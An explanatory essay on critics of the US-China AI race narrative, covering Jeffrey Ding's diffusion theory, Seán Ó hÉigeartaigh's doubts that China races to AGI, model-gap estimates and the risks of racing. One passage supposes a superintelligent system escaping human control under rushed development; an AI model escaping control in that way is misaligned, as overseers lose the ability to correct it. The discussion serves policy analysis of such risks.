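# Critics of the US-China AI race narrative: Jeffrey Ding, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others

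## What the AI race narrative claims and which parts its critics dispute

The AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first, and that the winner will gain a lasting prize. US officials, congressional advisers and technology executives have made versions of it, often to argue for building AI faster and regulating it less. In most versions, the prize goes to whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Some advocates look beyond AGI to superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of these tasks.

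The narrative has critics in political science, AI governance and philosophy, and the best known are Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The critics accept that the United States and China compete over AI, but they dispute what the two countries are competing for, whether China is trying to reach AGI first, and how a race would affect both countries.

It helps to split the narrative into four premises, because a critic can grant some of them and reject others:

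1. There is a finish line, either AGI or a vaguer "dominance" in AI.
2. Whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage.
3. China is running for it.
4. The United States must therefore put speed first.

The call for speed also needs an assumption that advocates often leave unstated, namely that racing is less dangerous than holding back.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote what is probably still the strongest version of the race narrative in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this passage in *The Manhattan Trap* as an open statement of what a racer has to believe. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic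 advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

Aschenbrenner also argued for an American lead on safety grounds. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he thought a comfortable lead would let developers slow down at the critical moment and use some of that time for safety work. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). On this view, a narrow lead is of little use because it leaves developers no room to slow down.

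Official versions of the narrative followed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove regulatory barriers to victory. President Trump has since summarized the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

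These advocates define winning the race differently. Aschenbrenner meant reaching superintelligence and the Commission meant reaching AGI, while the administration's goal of "dominance" has no clear endpoint. The argument for a lasting advantage depends heavily on superintelligence, so it is much weaker when officials use it to justify staying ahead in AI generally. Katzke and Futerman observed in late 2024 that staying ahead generally was still the main aim of US policy, and that this need not involve a race to superintelligence.

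To argue that China is taking part in the race, advocates can cite the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, which concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". This is good evidence of rivalry but weaker evidence of a sprint to AGI, because a country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap models and putting them in factories. The Commission's own researchers allow for this possibility in *Two Loops* (2026), which opens by describing a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, then describes "divergent national strategies" behind it.

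### Competition, race and arms race

People use "competition", "race" and "arms race" interchangeably, but each claim needs different evidence. In a competition, each side tries to do better than the other, perhaps on many fronts and with no end date, and both can end up better off. A race has an agreed end point, and the first to reach it gets the prize. In an arms race, two states build up military power in response to each other. An arms race needs no end point, but a state that cannot keep up may attack its rival's programme while it still can, a danger that ordinary competition lacks.

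No one seriously disputes that the US and China are competing, but there is less evidence that they are in an arms race over AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2025, for example, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. A government convinced that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips that could help build it.

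In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, former US under secretary of defense for policy Colin Kahl rejects the idea that the race has a single finish line. He sees the competition splitting into several domains: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one doesn't automatically carry over to another. Kahl therefore thinks the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines and infrastructure. He warns that selling high-end chips to China makes this split more likely.

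Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics offers a simpler division. In an October 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he separated three contests: frontier capability, domestic diffusion and international diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, sectors and regions. The domestic contest is over how widely each country uses AI at home, and the international one is over whose AI other countries adopt. Only the frontier contest has anything like a finish line. Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. He cites the Action Plan's support for adoption, so the plan is broader than the word "race" in its title suggests.

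Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, go further and call "who is winning?" the wrong question. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia designed with reduced specifications to comply with US export limits. American officials took those chips as proof that the controls leaked, and Chinese state media took them as proof that the blockade had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. The comparison shows how easily one event can serve as evidence for opposite accounts of who is ahead, though it doesn't show that no race exists.

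### How far apart the two countries are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary a good deal, mostly because researchers measure different things. Some measure the gap in time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

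Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record low of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". A record low of 6% in June cannot be on the same scale as 2.7% in March, so these numbers don't form a single trend. A small percentage gap could also still mean a lag of many months, since strong models can have similar scores near the top of a test.

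The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 changed many people's estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up at the frontier, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (2026).

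On harder tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. For UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious possible result, which was running code of its choosing on the target. The top American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

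Most leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough cross-check. Epoch AI puts that lag at four months on average since January 2026. The British institute's earlier estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evidence suggests that the best Chinese models in late 2026 are perhaps four to eight months behind overall, nearly level on some coding work and further behind on offensive cyber tasks. The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and an American crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's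 outputs).

The compute gap is far larger. According to Kahl's January 2026 figures, US firms have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. This sevenfold advantage has coincided with a lead of months in models. Efficiency is part of the explanation, and copying may be another. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts doubt that this explains everything.

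Either explanation weakens the case for a lasting advantage, because rivals can erase the lead within a year. Advocates can reasonably reply that if AI systems begin to automate AI research and progress becomes very fast, a lead of a few months could matter as much as a lead of decades does now. The current gap can't settle that disagreement, which depends on how abruptly capabilities will grow later.

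### Which critic disputes which premise

Criticism of the narrative predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, against treating AI as a zero-sum contest between the US and China.

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has since become the main critic of the idea that the race has a finish line. He thinks national power depends far more on how widely an economy adopts a technology than on who invents it first. This view also weakens the claim that the inventor gains a lasting advantage, but it still leaves countries plenty to compete over.

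Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes the premise that China is racing to AGI. He argues that the story of such a race comes mostly from American sources and that repeating it could start a real one. His position doesn't depend on Ding's, because AGI could be an enormous prize that Beijing has so far not chosen to pursue.

Other critics accept that there is a prize to win but dispute that the United States should race for it. Katzke and Futerman take this position in *The Manhattan Trap*. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) and extended it with Matthew Rendall in 2026.

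### Why racing could be self-defeating even if the prize is real

Katzke and Futerman start from the racer's assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

War is the most immediate danger. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent. If China sees an American project approaching that ability, it has reason to sabotage or strike the data centres before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this might be avoided. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the US has no reason to race either. The US might keep the project secret, which is implausible given its size and energy use.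 Or China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win, but that implies a race so close that the US has no lead to use for safety work. Chinese espionage could also shrink any lead, and preventing it would strengthen China's case for attacking.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either country would deliberately attack the other. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. They worry more about brinkmanship if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

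Even a state that avoided war would have to keep control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing imply a higher risk of losing control, though they take no position on how likely that is in general. A system able to overwhelm every military would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and an advantage that large probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop and test safeguards. Competition shortens that time further. If control did hold, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, so racing would be a poor way to defend liberal democracy.

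An advocate can reply that all this is regrettable but unavoidable, because a state that holds back alone loses everything. That would make this a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine.

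That threshold is low because the payoffs are stipulated, and the argument depends on winning alone being worth less than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks control is nearly solved, or who wants dominance as well as security, might value a solo win at 12, which would make racing the best move in every case. Katzke and Futerman exclude the desire for dominance by assuming that states mainly seek to survive. Talk of "global AI dominance" in Washington makes that assumption harder to defend than it was in 2024.

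They also show how a cautious state could end up racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. Racing would look safer, but if inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%, Washington would prefer to stop.

Katzke and Futerman, citing Ding and Allan Dafoe, note that if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, other states can adopt the technology too and stay roughly level, so no state gains a decisive advantage. If the benefits arrive suddenly, a decisive advantage may be possible, but pursuing it is dangerous. This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner but a much weaker one to officials who want a more limited advantage, such as a year's lead in cyber operations, which would be well worth having even if it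 never let anyone dominate the world.

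## Jeffrey Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention

Ding bases his objection to the race narrative on economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), and in an article for *International Studies Quarterly* the same year, he asked why past technological revolutions let some great powers overtake others. He argues that which country put the technology to use most widely explains the outcomes better than the usual answer, which country made the breakthrough. If the same holds for AI, a country gains much less from building the most powerful model first than the race narrative assumes.

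Ding's argument covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the steam engine and the computer. In an interview with The Wire China, he said they keep improving, have many uses, and reach their full effect only once other technologies change to fit them. Electricity's early uses included lighting, but the largest productivity gains came much later, when factories switched to electric power. Ding thinks AI is the strongest current candidate for such a technology, partly because patents in many fields cite AI patents and employers in many industries advertise for AI skills. He accepts that being first may matter most for narrower technologies, such as a new drug.

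### Two theories of how technology makes a country powerful

Ding mainly argues against leading-sector theory, the view that states rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. On this view, the dominant country can sell its products worldwide at monopoly prices for a few years and reinvest the profits before competitors catch up. Proponents of the race narrative reason similarly, but they expect the monopoly to last.

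| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Early, before rivals can copy the technology | Late, often decades after the first uses |
| Where the advantage lies | In inventing the technology and selling it first | In adopting it across the whole economy |
| How widely growth spreads | Mostly within a few new industries | Across many industries, including old ones |
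| What a country needs most | Elite researchers and heavy R&D spending | Many people with ordinary engineering skills |

An example with made-up numbers shows how adoption can outweigh a head start. Suppose a technology raises the output of any firm that adopts it by 20%. In the country that invented it, adopting firms account for 30% of the economy, so national output rises by 6%. In a country that started later, they account for 60%, so output rises by 12%. To match that without wider adoption, the inventor would need a version that raised each adopting firm's output by 40%. Over 20 years, the later starter's advantage is just under 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which is easy to overlook at the time. The example assumes that the later starter can obtain the technology, which export controls are meant to make harder.

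Ding argues that one country might reach 60% and another only 30% mainly because of differences in skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that produce many people able to apply a general-purpose technology. A firm can buy a machine or a software licence, but someone still has to fit it to the firm's work. Ding's example is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in running automated warehouses for a logistics firm controlled by Alibaba. An economy needs many people like Yuan, who can apply new technology without inventing it, before AI raises its productivity much.

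Other things matter too, including national wealth, shared technical standards and competition between firms. Ding told The Wire China that he focused on skills partly because they affect everything else.

### The three industrial revolutions

Britain became the leading economic power during the first industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840. Leading-sector theory attributes this to Britain's dominance of new industries such as cotton textiles, but Ding attributes it to mechanization across many industries, which cheap iron made possible. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on his book, describes how British associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night, also spread the necessary skills. Ding doesn't offer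 this as a full account of Britain's rise, and he told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book answers a narrower question.

According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have come out ahead in the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, because its scientists and chemical companies were among the best in the world. Instead, the United States overtook Britain, although it was far from the scientific frontier. Ding attributes this to machine tools that could cut wood and metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The owner of a broken rifle could replace one part instead of buying a new gun, and manufacturers used the same methods for sewing machines and bicycles. American industry adopted the new methods faster and more widely than European industry did, though its machines weren't necessarily better.

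Leading-sector theory is worst at explaining Japan's challenge to the United States in the late 20th century. Japanese firms took a commanding share of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, so under the theory Japan should have become the leading economic power, as many Americans feared it would. Ding found that Japanese businesses were much slower than American ones to adopt computers, and that Japan trained and attracted far fewer software engineers than the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, describes Japan as a country that knew how to innovate but not how to capitalize on its innovations.

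The three cases don't support Ding's argument equally well. Britain in the first industrial revolution and the United States in the third were leading inventors as well as leading adopters, so it is hard to say how much each role contributed. Ding (2023) acknowledged the general problem in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, saying that the two abilities often go together because a pioneer has a head start in adoption. The American rise before 1914 is better evidence, because the United States gained the most despite being behind in science.

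Ding also used a statistical test on a much larger group of countries to examine whether those with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. The results support his theory and make it less likely that the link between skills and adoption is limited to a few great powers. The test can't show that adoption then changes which country is most powerful, so that part of the argument still depends on the book's historical cases.

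### China's diffusion deficit

In "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power" (2023), Ding argued that most assessments of China repeat a mistake Western observers made about the Soviet Union after the Second World War, when they saw its impressive science and overlooked how poorly its economy put that science to use. Ding thinks China has a similar "diffusion deficit", meaning it's much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

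To measure this, he took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and sorted the relevant ones into two groups. Spending on research by a country's top three firms counted towards innovation, for example, while links between businesses and universities counted towards diffusion. China nearly matched the United States on innovation, with an average rank of 13.8 against 11.9, but was much further behind on diffusion, with 47.2 against 26.9.

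Ding also told the Commission that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and industrial software. He cited an index in a 2017 report that ranked China 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, a deliberately low bar, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States.

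This evidence has weaknesses. An average of rankings doesn't measure how far apart the countries are, and the result depends on which indicators Ding put in which group. Income may also explain part of the deficit. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries generally adopt new technology faster because their firms have more money to spend, and that China does best where the state pays, as with high-speed rail, or where an app costs users very little. In that case, the deficit would be real but should shrink if Chinese firms become richer.

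### What has changed since DeepSeek

Ding still defended his assessment in September 2024, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). That December he called China "a fast follower" in AI, according to EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). DeepSeek released R1 the following month. Chinese models have since stayed within months of American ones, so "fast follower" still seems about right at the frontier, but his evidence on adoption may now be out of date.

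Computer code allows a fairly direct comparison. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, the world's largest platform for sharing code. AI's share of new American code rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% by late 2024, according to IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*. China's share was then about 12%.

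This gap fits Ding's theory, but it probably exaggerates China's lag. Chinese programmers who use GitHub may not be typical, and OpenAI doesn't offer its tools in China. The data also end just before capable Chinese models became widely available. Daniotti and colleagues found that the American lead over other countries in general was already shrinking.

Martin Chorzempa's more recent doubts that China has a large lead in adoption suggest that Ding's view is still defensible, but they don't show that China is behind. On the available evidence, Ding's original finding looks plausible but dated.

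Ding complained in 2024 that Beijing had learned the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions, because it met its targets for research spending more reliably than those for education. Chinese policy has since changed. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 makes spreading AI through the economy a national goal, so Chinese leaders are no longer neglecting diffusion, if they ever were. It is less clear whether the policy will work. Ding thinks decentralized systems handle general-purpose technologies better because these technologies keep changing direction. For example, a government that had built its AI plans around image recognition would have had to start again when large language models arrived. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also blames regulatory obstacles for slow adoption, and a target from Beijing won't remove those by itself.

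Developers around the world, including many in the United States, now build on Chinese open-weight models, but their use abroad doesn't show that AI is spreading through China's own economy. Sinica's podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether open source might finally be closing China's diffusion deficit. Open models could help within China because firms in poorer provinces often can't afford expensive software. A free model removes part of that cost, though these firms still need computing power and people who can make the model useful.

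In Ding's theory, most of the economic gain from a technology goes to whoever uses it. If an American company cuts its costs with a free Chinese model, American productivity rises, which is nearly the opposite of what the race narrative suggests. China may gain influence over technical standards, and its developers may sell other services to the model's users, but they can't charge monopoly prices for something that anyone can download. So worldwide downloads are better evidence of China's influence than of its economic growth.

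Ding still sees the United States and China as rivals. In his reply to the roundtable, he wrote that the United States is "well positioned to win the artificial intelligence (AI) diffusion race". He defines winning as raising productivity across the economy for decades rather than building the best model first. He therefore wants Washington to support AI training at community colleges and help small businesses adopt the technology. He also thinks policymakers worry too much about innovations leaking to China, and he calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive because many of them add to America's supply of AI engineers.

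### Objections to Ding's theory

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. David Kang, an international relations scholar who contributed to Drezner and colleagues' roundtable, argued that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. China has four times the American population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy. In the early 1990s, Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%, so Japan was a real challenger. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, and China is much further behind in efficiency.

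That answers the point about population fairly well. But Kang also blamed Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and Ding's reply doesn't address this. Slow computerization could have been one of several causes of Japan's stagnation, and a single case can't show how much it mattered.

The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, pointed out that policymakers can't prepare for a general-purpose technology unless they can identify it in advance. Ding answered that patent data can help, for instance by showing how many kinds of invention draw on a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised what seems a harder problem: the book doesn't specify in advance which training systems count as good. If a system counts as good only because the technology spread, the explanation is circular. Ding conceded that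 he hadn't specified this, and said that the form of training had changed from night lectures to computer science degrees while its function stayed the same. His statistical test helps with the circularity because it measures skills separately from adoption, but it doesn't establish what kind of training AI requires.

Military power is a more serious problem for anyone using Ding's argument against the race narrative. A government with a model that can break into a rival's networks can use it at once, without waiting for factories and hospitals to adopt AI. Ding told a Senate committee in 2023 that his testimony mainly concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding 2023). He had also warned the Review Commission that a focus on innovation may be right for judging military power.

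Ding has a partial reply. In "Engines of Power" (2023), he and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly, after a delay, and partly through the wider economy. They argue that militaries gain most when they can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. This is a good reason to doubt that one breakthrough would quickly transform a whole military. It's much less reassuring about cyber operations, where a small team with the best model might do a lot of damage before anyone else catches up.

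The largest uncertainty is whether AGI would break the historical pattern. Wellisz (2024) writes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that the gains in Ding's theory take decades rather than years. People had to learn to use earlier technologies and redesign their workplaces around them. An AI that could do most cognitive work might do much of that learning and redesigning itself. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be unique for this reason, with its self-replication driving its spread. Ding doesn't answer them in his published reply to the roundtable.

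AGI could upset the theory in two ways. It could speed up adoption by supplying the skilled labour that firms lack, which would make skill infrastructure less important. It could also automate AI research, in which case the leader's technology might improve faster than rivals could spread older versions. In the earlier illustration, if the inventing country's technology raised each adopting firm's output by 60%, that country would gain 18% even with only 30% of its economy using it, more than the later starter's 12%.

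The coding data give some support to both sides. AI's share of new code rose from 5% to nearly 30% in about two years, much faster than electricity spread, so the lag can be shorter for software. Yet Daniotti and colleagues estimate that this raised American programmers' online contributions by only 3.6%, and the gains went mainly to experienced developers. That roughly fits Ding's emphasis on skills. But the tools of 2024 were far weaker than today's and helped programmers more than they replaced them, so we can infer little from these results about what AGI would do.

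Some delays would probably remain even then. People would still have to build the factories that AI designs, and hospitals and banks would still need regulators' approval before handing important decisions to AI. Research inside an AI company faces fewer of these obstacles, so it could move quickly while economic gains came slowly. Computing power could then replace skilled people as the main constraint. The United States has far more computing power than China, so Ding might still be right that America is better placed, but for a reason closer to the race narrative's than to his own.

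## Whether China is racing to AGI, and who promotes the idea that it is

If AGI could break the pattern Ding describes, it matters a great deal whether China is trying to build it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that it isn't. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 preprint that Springer published as a book chapter in 2026, he contends that the US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." In his view, the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

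He made the case again in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI. They argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it. They want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

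### How to tell whether a state is racing

A government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would probably make it an explicit goal, spend heavily on it, concentrate scarce chips in a few large clusters and keep the work secret. None of these signs is decisive. Governments announce goals they never fund, and a secret project would leave few traces, although a cluster big enough to train the most advanced models is hard to hide.

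A fair comparison has to include companies as well as governments. In the United States, private companies are trying to build AGI, while Washington has mostly controlled chip exports, bought AI for the military and removed regulation. So the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is good evidence that the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI, but Chinese companies could still be racing American ones.

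Secrecy is the easiest sign of a race to check, and the evidence on it mostly suggests that China isn't racing to AGI. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, which would be strange if their developers or the government expected the technology to decide the balance of power. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Beijing has warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information, but a government might do that to protect any valuable industry.

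### What Chinese leaders have committed to

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

By contrast, Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, sees the same initiative as proof that AGI is now part of China's plans for modernization. Johnson argues that officials have tied frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and that ministries, elite labs and companies are working together. This helps correct the idea that Beijing cares only about cheap applications, but milestones stretching to 2035 look more like a long industrial programme than a sprint.

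The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Liu takes the cautious verb as a sign that Beijing hasn't settled on an approach. But Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the sentence marks a real change. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and for years that was a reasonable way to read it. When the Politburo used the term in 2023, for example, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily defined it as systems able to do many tasks. The new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so that reading is now less plausible.

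Qian nonetheless calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will transform the world. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. But scientists who believe in AGI are gaining influence. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI will come from machines that act in the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo session chaired by Xi Jinping.

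In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer pointed out that prominent Chinese thinkers had voiced concern that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, which would make little sense if they didn't expect AI to transform the world. But their concern isn't evidence of a race, because a government that shared it might slow down or try to build AGI first.

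### Money and chips

Much of the public argument over spending dates from early 2025. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer's best example was a five-year Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The Skeptic replied that this came to $28 billion a year, spread over robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI, while the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for AGI.

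Chinese companies also invest less than their American counterparts. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024. According to Transformer, Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI start-ups, raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

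Chip use is more revealing than spending, because a huge training cluster has fewer possible uses than money does. According to ChinaTalk, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on a simple count for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, the scale American companies were building. But the chips were scattered across smaller centres, many of them underused. One ministry named AGI as a funding priority, alongside the metaverse, but the data centres it planned had just 1,024 chips each. Liu reported in 2026 that the government had still made no concerted move to centralize computing power.

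The Believer says that export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could. The Skeptic answers that no investor believes in AGI enough to combine the existing chips. But many of those chips may be too slow, or too hard to link together, to do the work of the best American ones, which weakens the Skeptic's reply.

The chip shortage is also hard to separate from China's aims, because a shortage can change what people aim for. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers have good reason to prefer theories in which computing power isn't decisive. Many of them think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, which would make China's factories and robots an advantage. They may well be sincere, but if the shortage helped to form that view, better chips could change it. The Nvidia H200 sales that Trump approved in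 December 2025 offer a partial test. China's earlier restraint would look more like a result of the shortage if Beijing steered those chips to one or two labs for enormous training runs, and more like a result of its stated aims if Beijing spread them across the economy.

Recent news about DeepSeek favours the Believer. The company is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and its valuation depends partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. This is the closest thing in the public evidence to direct state backing for an AGI lab. A state stake isn't a crash programme, but the Skeptic's figures date from 2025 and can't rule out such a programme now.

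### What Chinese developers want

Several leaders of China's top AI companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wants to "lead the world" in it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it his company's ultimate goal. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba was also talking publicly about superintelligence by October 2025, and that NBC News treated this as a challenge to the view that China cares only about practical uses.

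People who talk about AGI are not necessarily trying to build it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles", and warns that the term is often just a business buzzword. Not every executive uses the term. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI, and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei prefers to talk about practical problems.

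Asia Society found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is close to the ordinary one, so a lab that met it would have built what American companies are racing for. Some observers nonetheless find it reassuring because it is much less grand than Silicon Valley's talk of superintelligence.

Judging China's aims by the terms its developers use can also lead observers to underestimate its work toward AGI. Many American developers expect to reach AGI by having AI automate AI research. Qian reports that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that builds better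 AI. The institute did call its system a "self-evolving closed loop", but it presented the work as part of the state's push for AI adoption, and Qian says other state-backed labs use the AI+ Initiative to justify research aimed at AGI. The fact that the initiative doesn't mention AGI is therefore weaker evidence against a Chinese race to AGI than it first appears.

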